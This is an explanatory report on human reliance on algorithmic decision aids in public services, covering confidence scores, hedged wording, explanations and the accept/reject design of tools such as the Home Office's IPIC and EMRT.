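When a caseworker and the system disagree, a confidence score can help her do better than always or never switching to the system's answer only if the system is more accurate than she is at some confidence levels and less accurate at others. Of 100 cases with the same stated confidence, let c be the number the system gets right and h the number she gets right alone. Cases that both get right count in both totals, so c − h is the number only the system gets right minus the number only she gets right. At that confidence level, she does better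 by always switching when they disagree if c is larger, and by never switching if h is larger.

In this experiment the model was more accurate than the participants at every level (75% against 65% overall), and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that they knew marital status and the model didn't, but this made no significant difference. The extra fact may have been too weak a test, because leaving it out had reduced the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

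The same overlap appeared among professionals in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of examiners who used AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the food pipe. When wrong guidance led examiners to change a correct decision, they tended to have been less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable. A low confidence score would have warned them in many of those cases but would not have given them the answer, whereas a caseworker may be able to find it by ringing the applicant's employer.

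#### When the numbers are wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested badly calibrated confidence scores on 126 participants identifying cities from photographs. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Compared with the calibrated (70%) version, the overconfident version raised over-reliance by 13 percentage points, and the underconfident version raised under-reliance by 10. The calibrated AI improved participants' accuracy by about 12 points, and the other two versions improved it by about 7 each.

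Only about a quarter of the participants with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each practice case. About three-quarters then recognised it, but they also trusted the AI less and rejected more good advice, so their results did not improve significantly. A notice that "confidence scores may be too high" is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

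Under the right conditions, people can learn to adjust for misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants judged whether an AI was right 50 times in a row, seeing only its stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, which matched the group with standard scores. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence signalled a likely mistake, 44% of participants never learned to use them.

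Participants in that experiment found out at once whether each judgment was correct, which caseworkers rarely do. Right and wrong answers were also unusually easy to separate, since an ideal observer could have told them apart 97% of the time. An agency therefore shouldn't expect staff to recalibrate a score from experience.

Correcting the scores may not visibly change behaviour either. When Nizri and colleagues showed lay participants forecasts of rain and loan repayment, the participants' decisions correlated about as strongly with calibrated forecasts as with uncalibrated ones. But the calibration method, isotonic regression, preserves the order of the forecasts, so the correlation could hardly have changed much. Calibration matters most when a decision depends on a threshold, such as investigating every claim scored above 50%.

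The researchers got a stronger response by adjusting the displayed probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risks, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the study's setting, people would treat a stated 90% like 79%, so the software would display a number higher than the true one. A public agency would have trouble defending this to a claimant who asked what her real score was. Agreeing more closely with a model also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

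#### Professionals

Other recent results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displaying confidence made people agree more with correct advice and rely less on wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether question-answering teams switched to the AI's answer.

Professionals may need a different kind of help from lay people. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted the AI's answer in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. A low-confidence warning helps prevent staff from accepting wrong advice, which is the smaller problem for professionals like these. They might gain more from a high confidence score that they had good reason to believe.

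Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40% when it was wrong, and their own confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy. This result shows a need for the certainty cues that the developers plan to add to the screen, but it does not show that such cues work.

In an experiment reported in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When the screen also showed the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the average review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. Both changes would be welcome if the display directed the physicians to the doubtful outlines, but it could have produced the same results by merely reassuring them. An agency running a similar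 pilot should therefore also count the errors that staff catch.

### Doubt in words

The invented applicant's flag reads "possible undeclared income", and "possible" is one of the vaguest words the designer could have chosen. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that some readers take it to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%. People also give the same phrase a higher probability when it describes a common event, so a caseworker who believes that fraud is widespread may think undeclared income is more likely, given the same flag, than a colleague who doesn't.

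Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Showing the system's confidence as a number beside the phrase would leave less to the reader's interpretation.

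Language models can include such phrases in their answers, and Kim and colleagues tested what happens when they do. Their 404 online participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three groups saw answers from an AI that was right on half the questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Participants were right this often:

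| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group: plain answer | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group: hedged answer | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group: plain answer | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answer | 83% | 48% |

Hedges reduced over-reliance but did not end it, since people with no AI still did much better than those who saw hedges on the questions the AI got wrong. First-person hedges raised accuracy over all eight questions from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

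The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. A calibrated system would hedge more often when it was wrong, which should work better. In the table, first-person hedges lowered accuracy by three percentage points on right answers and raised it by about eight on wrong ones, so they would improve accuracy overall for answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they are evidence against hedging every answer.

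#### Checking a language model's stated confidence

When a language model writes "I'm 90% sure", that statement is also generated text and can be as wrong as the answer it accompanies. The model's internal probabilities don't solve this problem, because they measure how likely a particular wording is, not whether it is true. If a correct answer can be phrased in ten ways, the model may assign each phrasing a low probability. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models were often overconfident and that their verbal hedges were poorly matched to their accuracy.

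Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that this worked about as well with phrases (faithfulness scores of 0.73–0.78) as with numbers (0.78–0.81). But the internal confidence can itself be too high. To check whether it is, an agency has to ask the model real questions about the agency's own rules, have experts mark the answers, and count how many were right at each level of stated confidence.

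With verbal hedges, someone also has to decide what number each phrase stands for. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists 115 phrases, each with the average of about 336 human ratings. Using a language model to do the conversion is riskier because, according to research described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, models give the same phrase a higher probability when they are inclined to treat the statement it qualifies as true.

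The length of an answer can also unintentionally signal confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. When an assistant writes three smooth paragraphs about a supplement and then adds "please verify", the caseworker gets conflicting signals.

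### Withholding the recommendation when confidence is low

The software could hide a recommendation that is likely to be wrong. The caseworker then can't over-rely on it, but she also loses any correct advice it contained.

A single cut-off for all cases would be crude. In the food-benefit experiment, the break-even accuracy was about 81% for easy questions and 17% for hard ones. Withholding every suggestion below 70% would remove a lot of useful help on hard questions and still show some harmful suggestions on easy ones. It would be better to set the cut-off for each kind of question by comparing the system's accuracy with that of unaided staff.

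Showing two possible answers may be a useful compromise. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was right only 38% of the time. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. The paper also reports that people who saw the model's output on these questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so showing a second answer did not eliminate over-reliance.

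Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 online participants eight decisions about personal finance. In one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle four decisions and displayed "No advice available". Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of the AI's advice on the last two decisions rose from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else it fell from 73% to 68%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

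Caseworkers probably resemble the confident group more closely, so showing them fewer recommendations might make them more receptive to the ones they see. But Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random, and the advice they showed was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether more receptive people would also have accepted more bad advice. An agency should therefore make sure the recommendations it still shows are good before it makes staff more willing to accept them.

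*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested different ways of telling people that an AI was leaving a decision to them, and found that changing the message could improve overall accuracy. If a benefits system left the space blank when it had no recommendation, the claim would look like an unflagged one, and a caseworker might assume that the software had found nothing wrong. The message "No recommendation: two of three bank statements are missing" prevents that mistake and tells the caseworker which documents to request.

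## Do reasons help caseworkers catch a wrong recommendation?

Reasons can help a caseworker catch a wrong recommendation if they point her to something she can check in the file, just as a message about missing bank statements helps because she can act on it. Many reasons don't do this, and in several experiments, reasons that people could not easily check made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

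### Five reasons for one refusal

Suppose the software proposes refusing the invented applicant's claim because her income is too high. The limit is £1,500 a month, and the software has taken a figure of £1,900 from a January payroll record. Her employer cut her shifts in February, so she now earns £1,200 and qualifies. Her latest payslip is in the file. The screen could give any of these reasons:

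| Kind of reason | What the screen says | Would it help the caseworker find the old figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors with weights | "Income +38, household size −6, savings +2" | Partly. She learns that income mattered, but not what figure the software used. |
| The rule applied | "Income of £1,900 a month is above the £1,500 limit" | Yes, if she compares £1,900 with the payslip. |
| What would change the result | "Grant if income were £1,500 or less" | Probably. She learns that the case turns on income. |
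| Similar past cases | "The agency refused nine of the ten most similar claims" | No. The software looked for people earning about £1,900, so the comparison repeats the mistake. |
| Global information about the model | "Income usually matters most. Payroll data may be three months old." | Only if she applies the general warning to this claim. |

The rule works best here mainly because it includes the figure. The other reasons would work much better if the screen added "Income: £1,900 (payroll record, January)", since a caseworker who knows about the lost shifts would see at once that the January record is too early to reflect them.

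Some systems can't give all five. A rule engine can show which rule it applied, because people wrote the rules. A complex trained model usually has no single rule, so developers use methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each fact raised or lowered the result. Global information is the least useful for a single claim, but it can correct false beliefs about the model. In Douglas County, several workers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the risk score, and a list of the model's inputs would have corrected this belief.

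### A faithful account can be a bad reason

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system reached its output. A faithful explanation can still be a bad reason for a decision, because a good reason must be a true fact that justifies the decision under the rules. For example, "Income of £1,900 is above the limit" accurately describes what the software did, but it is a bad reason for refusing the claim because the applicant doesn't earn £1,900.

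An explanation can also give reasons that played no part in the recommendation. A risk model might flag a claim because the applicant recently changed address, and a language model might then explain the flag with a fluent paragraph about income limits. A caseworker could check that paragraph and find it correct without examining the actual reason for the flag.

An agency needs faithful accounts of how its software reaches recommendations so it can find faults, and good reasons so it can defend its decisions to applicants. A caseworker deciding a claim mostly needs good reasons and the evidence for them. Much of the research on "explanations" doesn't separate such reasons from faithful accounts. In some of the experiments below, the researchers or a second AI wrote the explanation separately from the system that gave the answer. Those results show how people respond to arguments for an answer,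 whether or not the arguments describe how the model reached it.

### Why two well-known experiments disagree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online participants for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. Earlier studies had often used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it would look helpful. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

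Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

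The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. For example, a highlighted opening sentence full of praise could lead someone to miss a complaint at the end of the review. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every option, so participants could read a reasonable case for a wrong answer.

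On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may therefore have come to rely on the AI less. The paper's general claim that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it is right, is therefore too broad.

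*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 online participants had to find the way out of a maze. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

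| What the researchers changed | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Drew the route on a small maze (10 × 10 squares) | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a large maze (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Wrote the route in words ("left, left, up…") instead of drawing it | Higher than with the drawing, and no clear improvement on having no explanation |
| Turned the drawn route blue after it crossed a wall, on a large maze | 0%, among only 15 participants |
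| Paid 50 cents for each correct large maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

#### The cost-benefit account

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In a small maze, people can find the exit quickly themselves, so seeing the AI's route drawn on the maze saves them little effort. In a large maze it saves a lot, because checking whether the route crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. Following a long list of written directions is nearly as hard as solving the maze, so people don't bother to check them.

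A simple inequality captures the idea, although the paper doesn't use one. A caseworker checks a recommendation if

q × d × B > k,

where q is the chance, as she sees it, that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, B is what she gains by catching it, and k is the effort of checking. Suppose she thinks one recommendation in five is wrong, a check would reveal nine mistakes in ten, and catching one is worth 30 minutes of work to her. She will then spend up to 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes on a check. That is enough to compare an income figure with a payslip, but not to rework the whole claim.

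If a caseworker thinks only one recommendation in fifty is wrong, the most time she will spend checking one falls to about half a minute, and she may not even open the payslip. On this account, caseworkers check a more accurate system less, so they are more likely to miss the mistakes it still makes. They also weigh the benefit of checking to themselves, and a wrongful refusal could leave an applicant unable to pay her rent without affecting the caseworker at all.

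In a fifth study, participants could work with only the AI's answer for the full reward, or also get an explanation for a smaller reward. They gave up more of the reward for a drawn route than for a written one, and more in medium mazes than in small ones. This supports the idea that people notice how much effort an explanation saves.

#### How much of the dispute the account settles

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's review task may have been too easy for explanations to save much effort, and that the arguments about the logic questions may have been too hard to check. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing Bansal's results and didn't measure how much effort the tasks took. If researchers can always call a task too easy or an explanation too difficult, the account will fit almost any result.

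Another difference is that Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a screen that already showed the AI's confidence, while Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with the AI's answer alone. An explanation could help people who would otherwise see only the answer without helping those who already see a good confidence score.

The mazes were also an unusually favourable test for explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP only roughly show how a model reached its output and don't necessarily show whether that output is right. The steps a rule engine takes are more like the route drawn through a maze, because a caseworker can follow each one.

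But even that comparison is limited, because the participants could trust the maze itself and only the route could be wrong. In the applicant's case, the software's reasoning is correct, since £1,900 is more than £1,500, but the income figure is out of date. A caseworker who checked only the reasoning would not find the error.

### Later experiments with written explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that making AI answers easier to check did not always lead people to check them better. In the experiment, 162 online participants judged answers that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant passages, and a third had only an explanation by a language model. The two middle columns below are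 calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| What participants had | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% | 86% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% | 81% |

People shown the explanation were the fastest, but they accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people shown the passages. They were as confident in their judgments as the others and trusted the AI more. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so an agency that piloted these three designs and looked only at accuracy, speed and staff opinion might well choose the explanation.

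At first sight, this result contradicts the cost-benefit account, because an explanation that saved effort raised over-reliance. But these participants could not compare the explanation with the article. It helped them reach a decision faster without making it easier to find out whether the answer was true. The researchers had also prompted the model to justify whatever answer it received. (It sometimes refused and explained why the answer was wrong, which presumably helped a few people.)

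But the passages also led people to reject more right answers, and on questions that required a list or a summary, the full article gave the highest accuracy. If the AI was right more than about 74% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people with the explanation would make fewer mistakes overall than people with the passages, but they would still miss far more of the AI's errors. An agency that cares more about wrongful refusals than about extra checking might therefore still prefer the passages.

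In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants the explanation and the evidence together. Participants saw an AI's verdict on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

When the evidence was one click away, explanations made no significant difference to whether people used the AI's verdict, so they neither clearly increased over-reliance nor reduced it. People used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% with neither. For right verdicts, the figures were 76%, 71% and 73%.

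Participants read less when they were given an explanation. Only a little over half opened all the evidence documents, compared with 83% of those who got no explanation. This apparently did little harm in a five-minute task about windmills. A benefits officer with a full queue might stop at the explanation more often, even though she needs to see the applicant's payslip. It would be safer to show the payslip's date and figure next to the software's figure than to leave them behind a button.

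*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce over-reliance. Links to sources also helped. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets the study as evidence that features which make an answer easier to check work differently from features which make it seem more authoritative or complete.

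That distinction fits the newer results better than reading effort does. An explanation may be short and easy to read but still give the caseworker nothing to check it against.

### Biased models and clinicians

A model can also be wrong because it treats a group unfairly, and showing its reasons may do little to help caseworkers catch this. In a 2023 JAMA trial, Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not undo a biased model's effect on clinicians' decisions.

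Other clinical results are less direct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the screen also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI. The additional gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct, so it can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

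Jabbour's result probably also applies to benefits work when the bias is in how a model weighs the facts. DWP's model for advance payments referred claimants aged 35 and over more often, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. If a screen had listed "age 38" as a factor in one claim, the reviewer could not have known that the model gave age too much weight, because only a comparison of many claims could show that.

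*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations in medicine, recommends using global explanations to detect systematic bias, together with measures of how fairly the model treats different groups. Finding such bias is a job for the agency's analysts. The guide also warns that the main factors behind right and wrong predictions may overlap. A caseworker would then see much the same reasons for a wrong recommendation as for a right one.

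Jabbour's finding is less relevant to mistakes that contradict a document or a written rule. A benefits officer doesn't need to understand the model to see that a January income figure is older than an April payslip. She also has a legal limit to apply, while a clinician reading an ambiguous scan has no equivalent.

### What child-welfare workers asked for

For Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?*, the starting point was what workers themselves wanted from a screen. They interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, who were already using its risk score, and discussed ten possible changes with them. Not everyone had time to discuss every idea:

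| Idea | Workers who expected it to help |
|---|---|
| Choose which facts or people the model counts | 8 of 8 |
| See factors that the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| See which factors the model did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| See what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |

The most popular idea would let workers add context that the model lacked. One supervisor described a father who went to jail ten years ago and has since become "a productive citizen". The model uses the old record but can't account for the change. The applicant's income raised the same problem, but here no newer document replaces the old one, so someone who knows the family has to supply the correction.

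Staff who can change the inputs could remove facts until the score matched their own judgment. Two screeners worried about introducing their own biases. Workers proposed showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with the screener's explanation of the change.

Many workers wanted detail behind each factor. One screener, shown the example "this is the mother's fourth referral", asked what was in the reports. The reports might all concern the same incident, or come from neighbours who keep reporting each other. A weight beside "four referrals" would show her how much the reports influenced the score, but she would need to know what was in them to judge whether that influence was justified.

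Some workers thought that seeing the outcomes of similar past cases would make decisions more consistent or easier to defend. Others objected to the whole idea, including a supervisor who said, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." One screener feared that people would expect similar families to have similar futures and so repeat old biases.

All five workers who discussed the question agreed that the score predicted a different kind of risk from the one they were assessing. They were thinking about harm in the coming days or months, while the model predicted removal from home within two years. Even a perfect list of factors would not resolve that difference, though it might help a worker see why her conclusion differed from the model's prediction.

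These interviews showed what workers expected to find useful but did not test whether any of the ideas would improve decisions. Some workers also wanted the factors so that they could justify disagreeing with the score. That could help a worker who is right, but it could also help a mistaken worker argue her case, and Douglas County's teams already had many explanations for scores they didn't like.

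#### Sibyl, the MIT tool

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere built and refined an explanation tool called Sibyl with screeners at a child-welfare department in Colorado. According to MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, the researchers watched teams spend most of a discussion of about ten minutes on a family's risk factors. They then designed a screen with coloured bars showing how far each factor had raised or lowered the model's score. Four other screens explained the model differently, including one that compared the case with past cases that had similar scores.

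More than 90% of the screeners found the bars useful, and the bars generally increased their trust in the model. They disliked the comparison with past cases because they feared it would lead to decisions based on those cases instead of the current report. They cared more about how a factor such as a child's age affected the score than about how the model worked. The model used more than 100 factors, and several confused the screeners, so the researchers began rewriting the descriptions in plainer language.

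The researchers had not yet measured whether the bars changed real decisions, let alone whether screeners caught more wrong scores. They planned to do so before deploying the tool. Until someone does, the increase in trust could be good or bad news, since the participants with AI explanations in Irons's experiment also trusted the AI more while missing most of its mistakes. (Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the risk score, was one of Sibyl's authors.)

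#### Why a factor is not a cause

Alexandra Zytek, the lead author, gave MIT News an example of how easily people can misread the bars. The explanation compares a child with others in the database, so three past abuse referrals may lower the child's score if the others had more on average. This looks absurd to a reader who doesn't know about the comparison.

In a simple model that adds up its factors, the contribution of one factor is

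weight × (this case's value − average value).

Suppose each past referral adds half a point to the score and the average child in the database has five referrals. The bar for a child with three is then 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1. It points down because three is fewer than average, even though each referral raises the score. A screener who wrongly concludes that the three referrals made the child safer may reject a score that is working as intended.

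A bar that points up doesn't identify a cause either. If neighbours keep reporting a mother, her referral count will rise, and perhaps her score, even if her child is in no more danger. A benefits model may associate a recent house move with undeclared income. That could be because many people who move have also changed jobs and are waiting for new payslips. The applicant's move would raise her score even if she had declared all her income.

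Reasons that say what would change the result can also be mistaken for causes. "The score would be 4 if she had not moved" may be true of the model, but it doesn't mean that not moving would have made her more honest. The same wording is safer for a legal rule, because an income below £1,500 would change her entitlement. For a model's factors, the screen could at least show the comparison, such as "3 past referrals (average in these records: 5)".

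## What should the software ask for when a caseworker accepts or rejects?

After reading a recommendation and the reasons for it, a caseworker accepts it, rejects it or puts it aside. The software's designers decide how much work each choice takes. If rejecting takes longer than accepting, a busy caseworker has a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the case. Making both choices equally slow removes that reason, but staff may then fill in any required form without thinking. The caseworker studies described earlier did not vary how much work each choice took, so most of the evidence comes from systems that agencies and companies have used.

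### The buttons in the Home Office's IPIC tool

IPIC, the Home Office's tool for immigration cases, is rule-based, although news reports often call it AI. According to the ICO's notice, the department writes the rules itself, and managers can narrow the resulting list of recommendations to suit their priorities.

The campaign group Privacy International (2025) used redacted manuals for the tool, disclosed by the Home Office, in a complaint to the ICO. A caseworker considers the recommendation in a review tab, and other tabs hold the person's data. She can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. If she rejects it, she has to pick a reason from a drop-down list, but she can accept it without giving one. She can change her decision later, and has longer to do so after a rejection than after an acceptance. The tool also produces reports for managers.

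Suppose a rule recommends enforcement action against a man because his record shows no open application, but a letter in another tab confirms that he applied last week. The caseworker only has to click to accept the recommendation, but to reject it she has to find the letter and then choose a reason. Her acceptance would look the same whether she had read every tab or none.

The Home Office told the ICO that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. Privacy International's complaint describes this step differently. A second entry gives the caseworker another chance to notice a mistake, but she has already accepted the recommendation by then and may treat the second step as paperwork.

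How much the accept button matters also depends on what IPIC recommends, which is disputed. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which cases to work on first, and never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* cites training materials that mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. The ICO examined the withheld material and did not accept that the training guide showed a broader use. But its notice also quotes the Home Office as saying that the rules recommend what the next immigration action could be, which goes beyond suggesting the order of cases.

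### Does the design push staff towards acceptance?

*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (Privacy International, 2025) describes the requirement to give reasons only for rejections, and the different time limits, as "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. Privacy International had earlier asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations automatically when rejecting them takes more work.

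The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also says that reasons for rejection help it find faults in the rules and the data.

That last point is a good argument for collecting reasons, especially in a rule-based system, where one caseworker's clear explanation could lead to a correction that helps many people. The Home Office otherwise checks its rules and data once a year, using a random sample. The data needs checking, because Privacy International reports that thousands of cases have already had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

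However, neither encouragement nor the lack of targets makes rejecting a recommendation as quick as accepting it. As in the annotation experiment described earlier, the extra effort may deter people from correcting mistakes. A simple model shows when a small amount of effort could matter. Let q be the chance, as the caseworker sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Let B be what getting the case right is worth to her, in minutes of work, and r the extra minutes that a rejection takes. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, she rejects when

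q > 1/2 + r / (2B).

If accepting and rejecting take the same time, a caseworker rejects any recommendation that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting takes 30 seconds longer, she has to be more confident that the recommendation is wrong before she rejects it. If she would spend up to 30 minutes to get the case right, the threshold rises only from 50% to about 51%. But if she is tired and behind, and would spend only two minutes, it rises to about 63%, and she accepts some recommendations that she believes are probably wrong.

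In this model, a drop-down list that is trivial for a caseworker with time is an obstacle for one with a backlog. That supports Privacy International's concern about workload, but it doesn't show that IPIC's users accept too many recommendations. The group inferred the pressure from the tool's design and guidance, not from a count of wrong recommendations that staff had accepted. The Home Office could test the claim directly by removing the requirement to give a reason for some randomly chosen recommendations, then checking whether rejections increased and whether the extra rejections were correct.

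The different time limits are harder to defend, because a mistaken acceptance can lead to enforcement against someone, while a mistaken rejection usually means that the department does not take that action yet. Caseworkers should have at least as long to change an acceptance as a rejection, even though a longer period for rejections may reassure a hesitant caseworker that saying no is not final.

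Even without targets, if managers' reports listed each officer's rejections, an officer with an unusually high number might feel the same pressure as Allegheny's call screeners. Reports that counted rejections by rule would help the Home Office find faults without singling out the staff who reported them.

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025, asking the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through IPIC and a second tool, or at least to comply with data-protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) still listed no outcome.

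In its notice of November 2024, the ICO decided only which documents the Home Office could withhold under freedom-of-information law. It accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", but it did not rule on this complaint.

### A review with only two answers

The second tool in the complaint is the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). The Home Office makes some people on immigration bail wear a GPS ankle tag, and officials review every three months whether the tracking is still appropriate. The tool automatically calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. It also recommends either keeping the tag on or moving the person to a "non-fitted device", which requires them to submit biometric information several times a day.

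The reviewer can accept or reject the recommendation, but the tool has no option to recommend ending monitoring altogether. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) lists three review forms, titled "EM Maintained", "Already on NFD" and "NFD Suitable", where EM means electronic monitoring and NFD means a non-fitted device. A reviewer who thinks that any tracking is excessive has no button for that view, and rejecting the ankle tag only points her towards the non-fitted device.

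A reject button also comes too late to correct the harm score. According to Privacy International, an unpublished policy seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions, and the tool uses these periods to assess compliance. A flat battery could therefore count against someone. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may not realise that she should question this. She needs a way to dispute the input data as well as the recommendation.

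The tool also supplies the prewritten sentence "I have decided it is proportionate" for the record. The reviewer is supposed to judge proportionality herself, by weighing the intrusion on this person against the reasons for tracking them. The sentence would read the same whether or not she had weighed them. Anyone who later checked the file would see a first-person statement of reasoning that she hadn't written.

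Writing individual reasons would have been a modest amount of work for decisions about whether to track someone around the clock. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews in an 80-day period of 2023, which is about 21 a day. If a reviewer took five minutes to write why tracking was still justified for each person, the team would have spent less than two hours a day on it in total.

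The evidence conflicts on when the Home Office stopped using the tool. Privacy International was still asking the ICO to halt it in August 2025.

### What else could the screen ask for?

In the invented applicant's case, the software proposes a refusal because a January record puts her monthly income at £1,900, while her latest payslip shows £1,200. The controls on the screen could affect whether her caseworker finds the old figure:

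| Control | What the caseworker does | Would it expose the old figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for rejection only | Picks a reason if she disagrees | No. She has to notice the mistake first. |
| Reasons for both choices | Explains the decision either way | Perhaps, if she looks for evidence to cite |
| Named check | Enters the date and amount of the latest payslip before accepting | Yes, if she opens the payslip |
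| Second review | Sends the proposed decision to a colleague | Perhaps, if the colleague starts from the documents |
| Edit before approval | Confirms or corrects each fact in the proposed decision | Perhaps, if income is one of the facts |
| Batch approval | Accepts this refusal together with many others | No |

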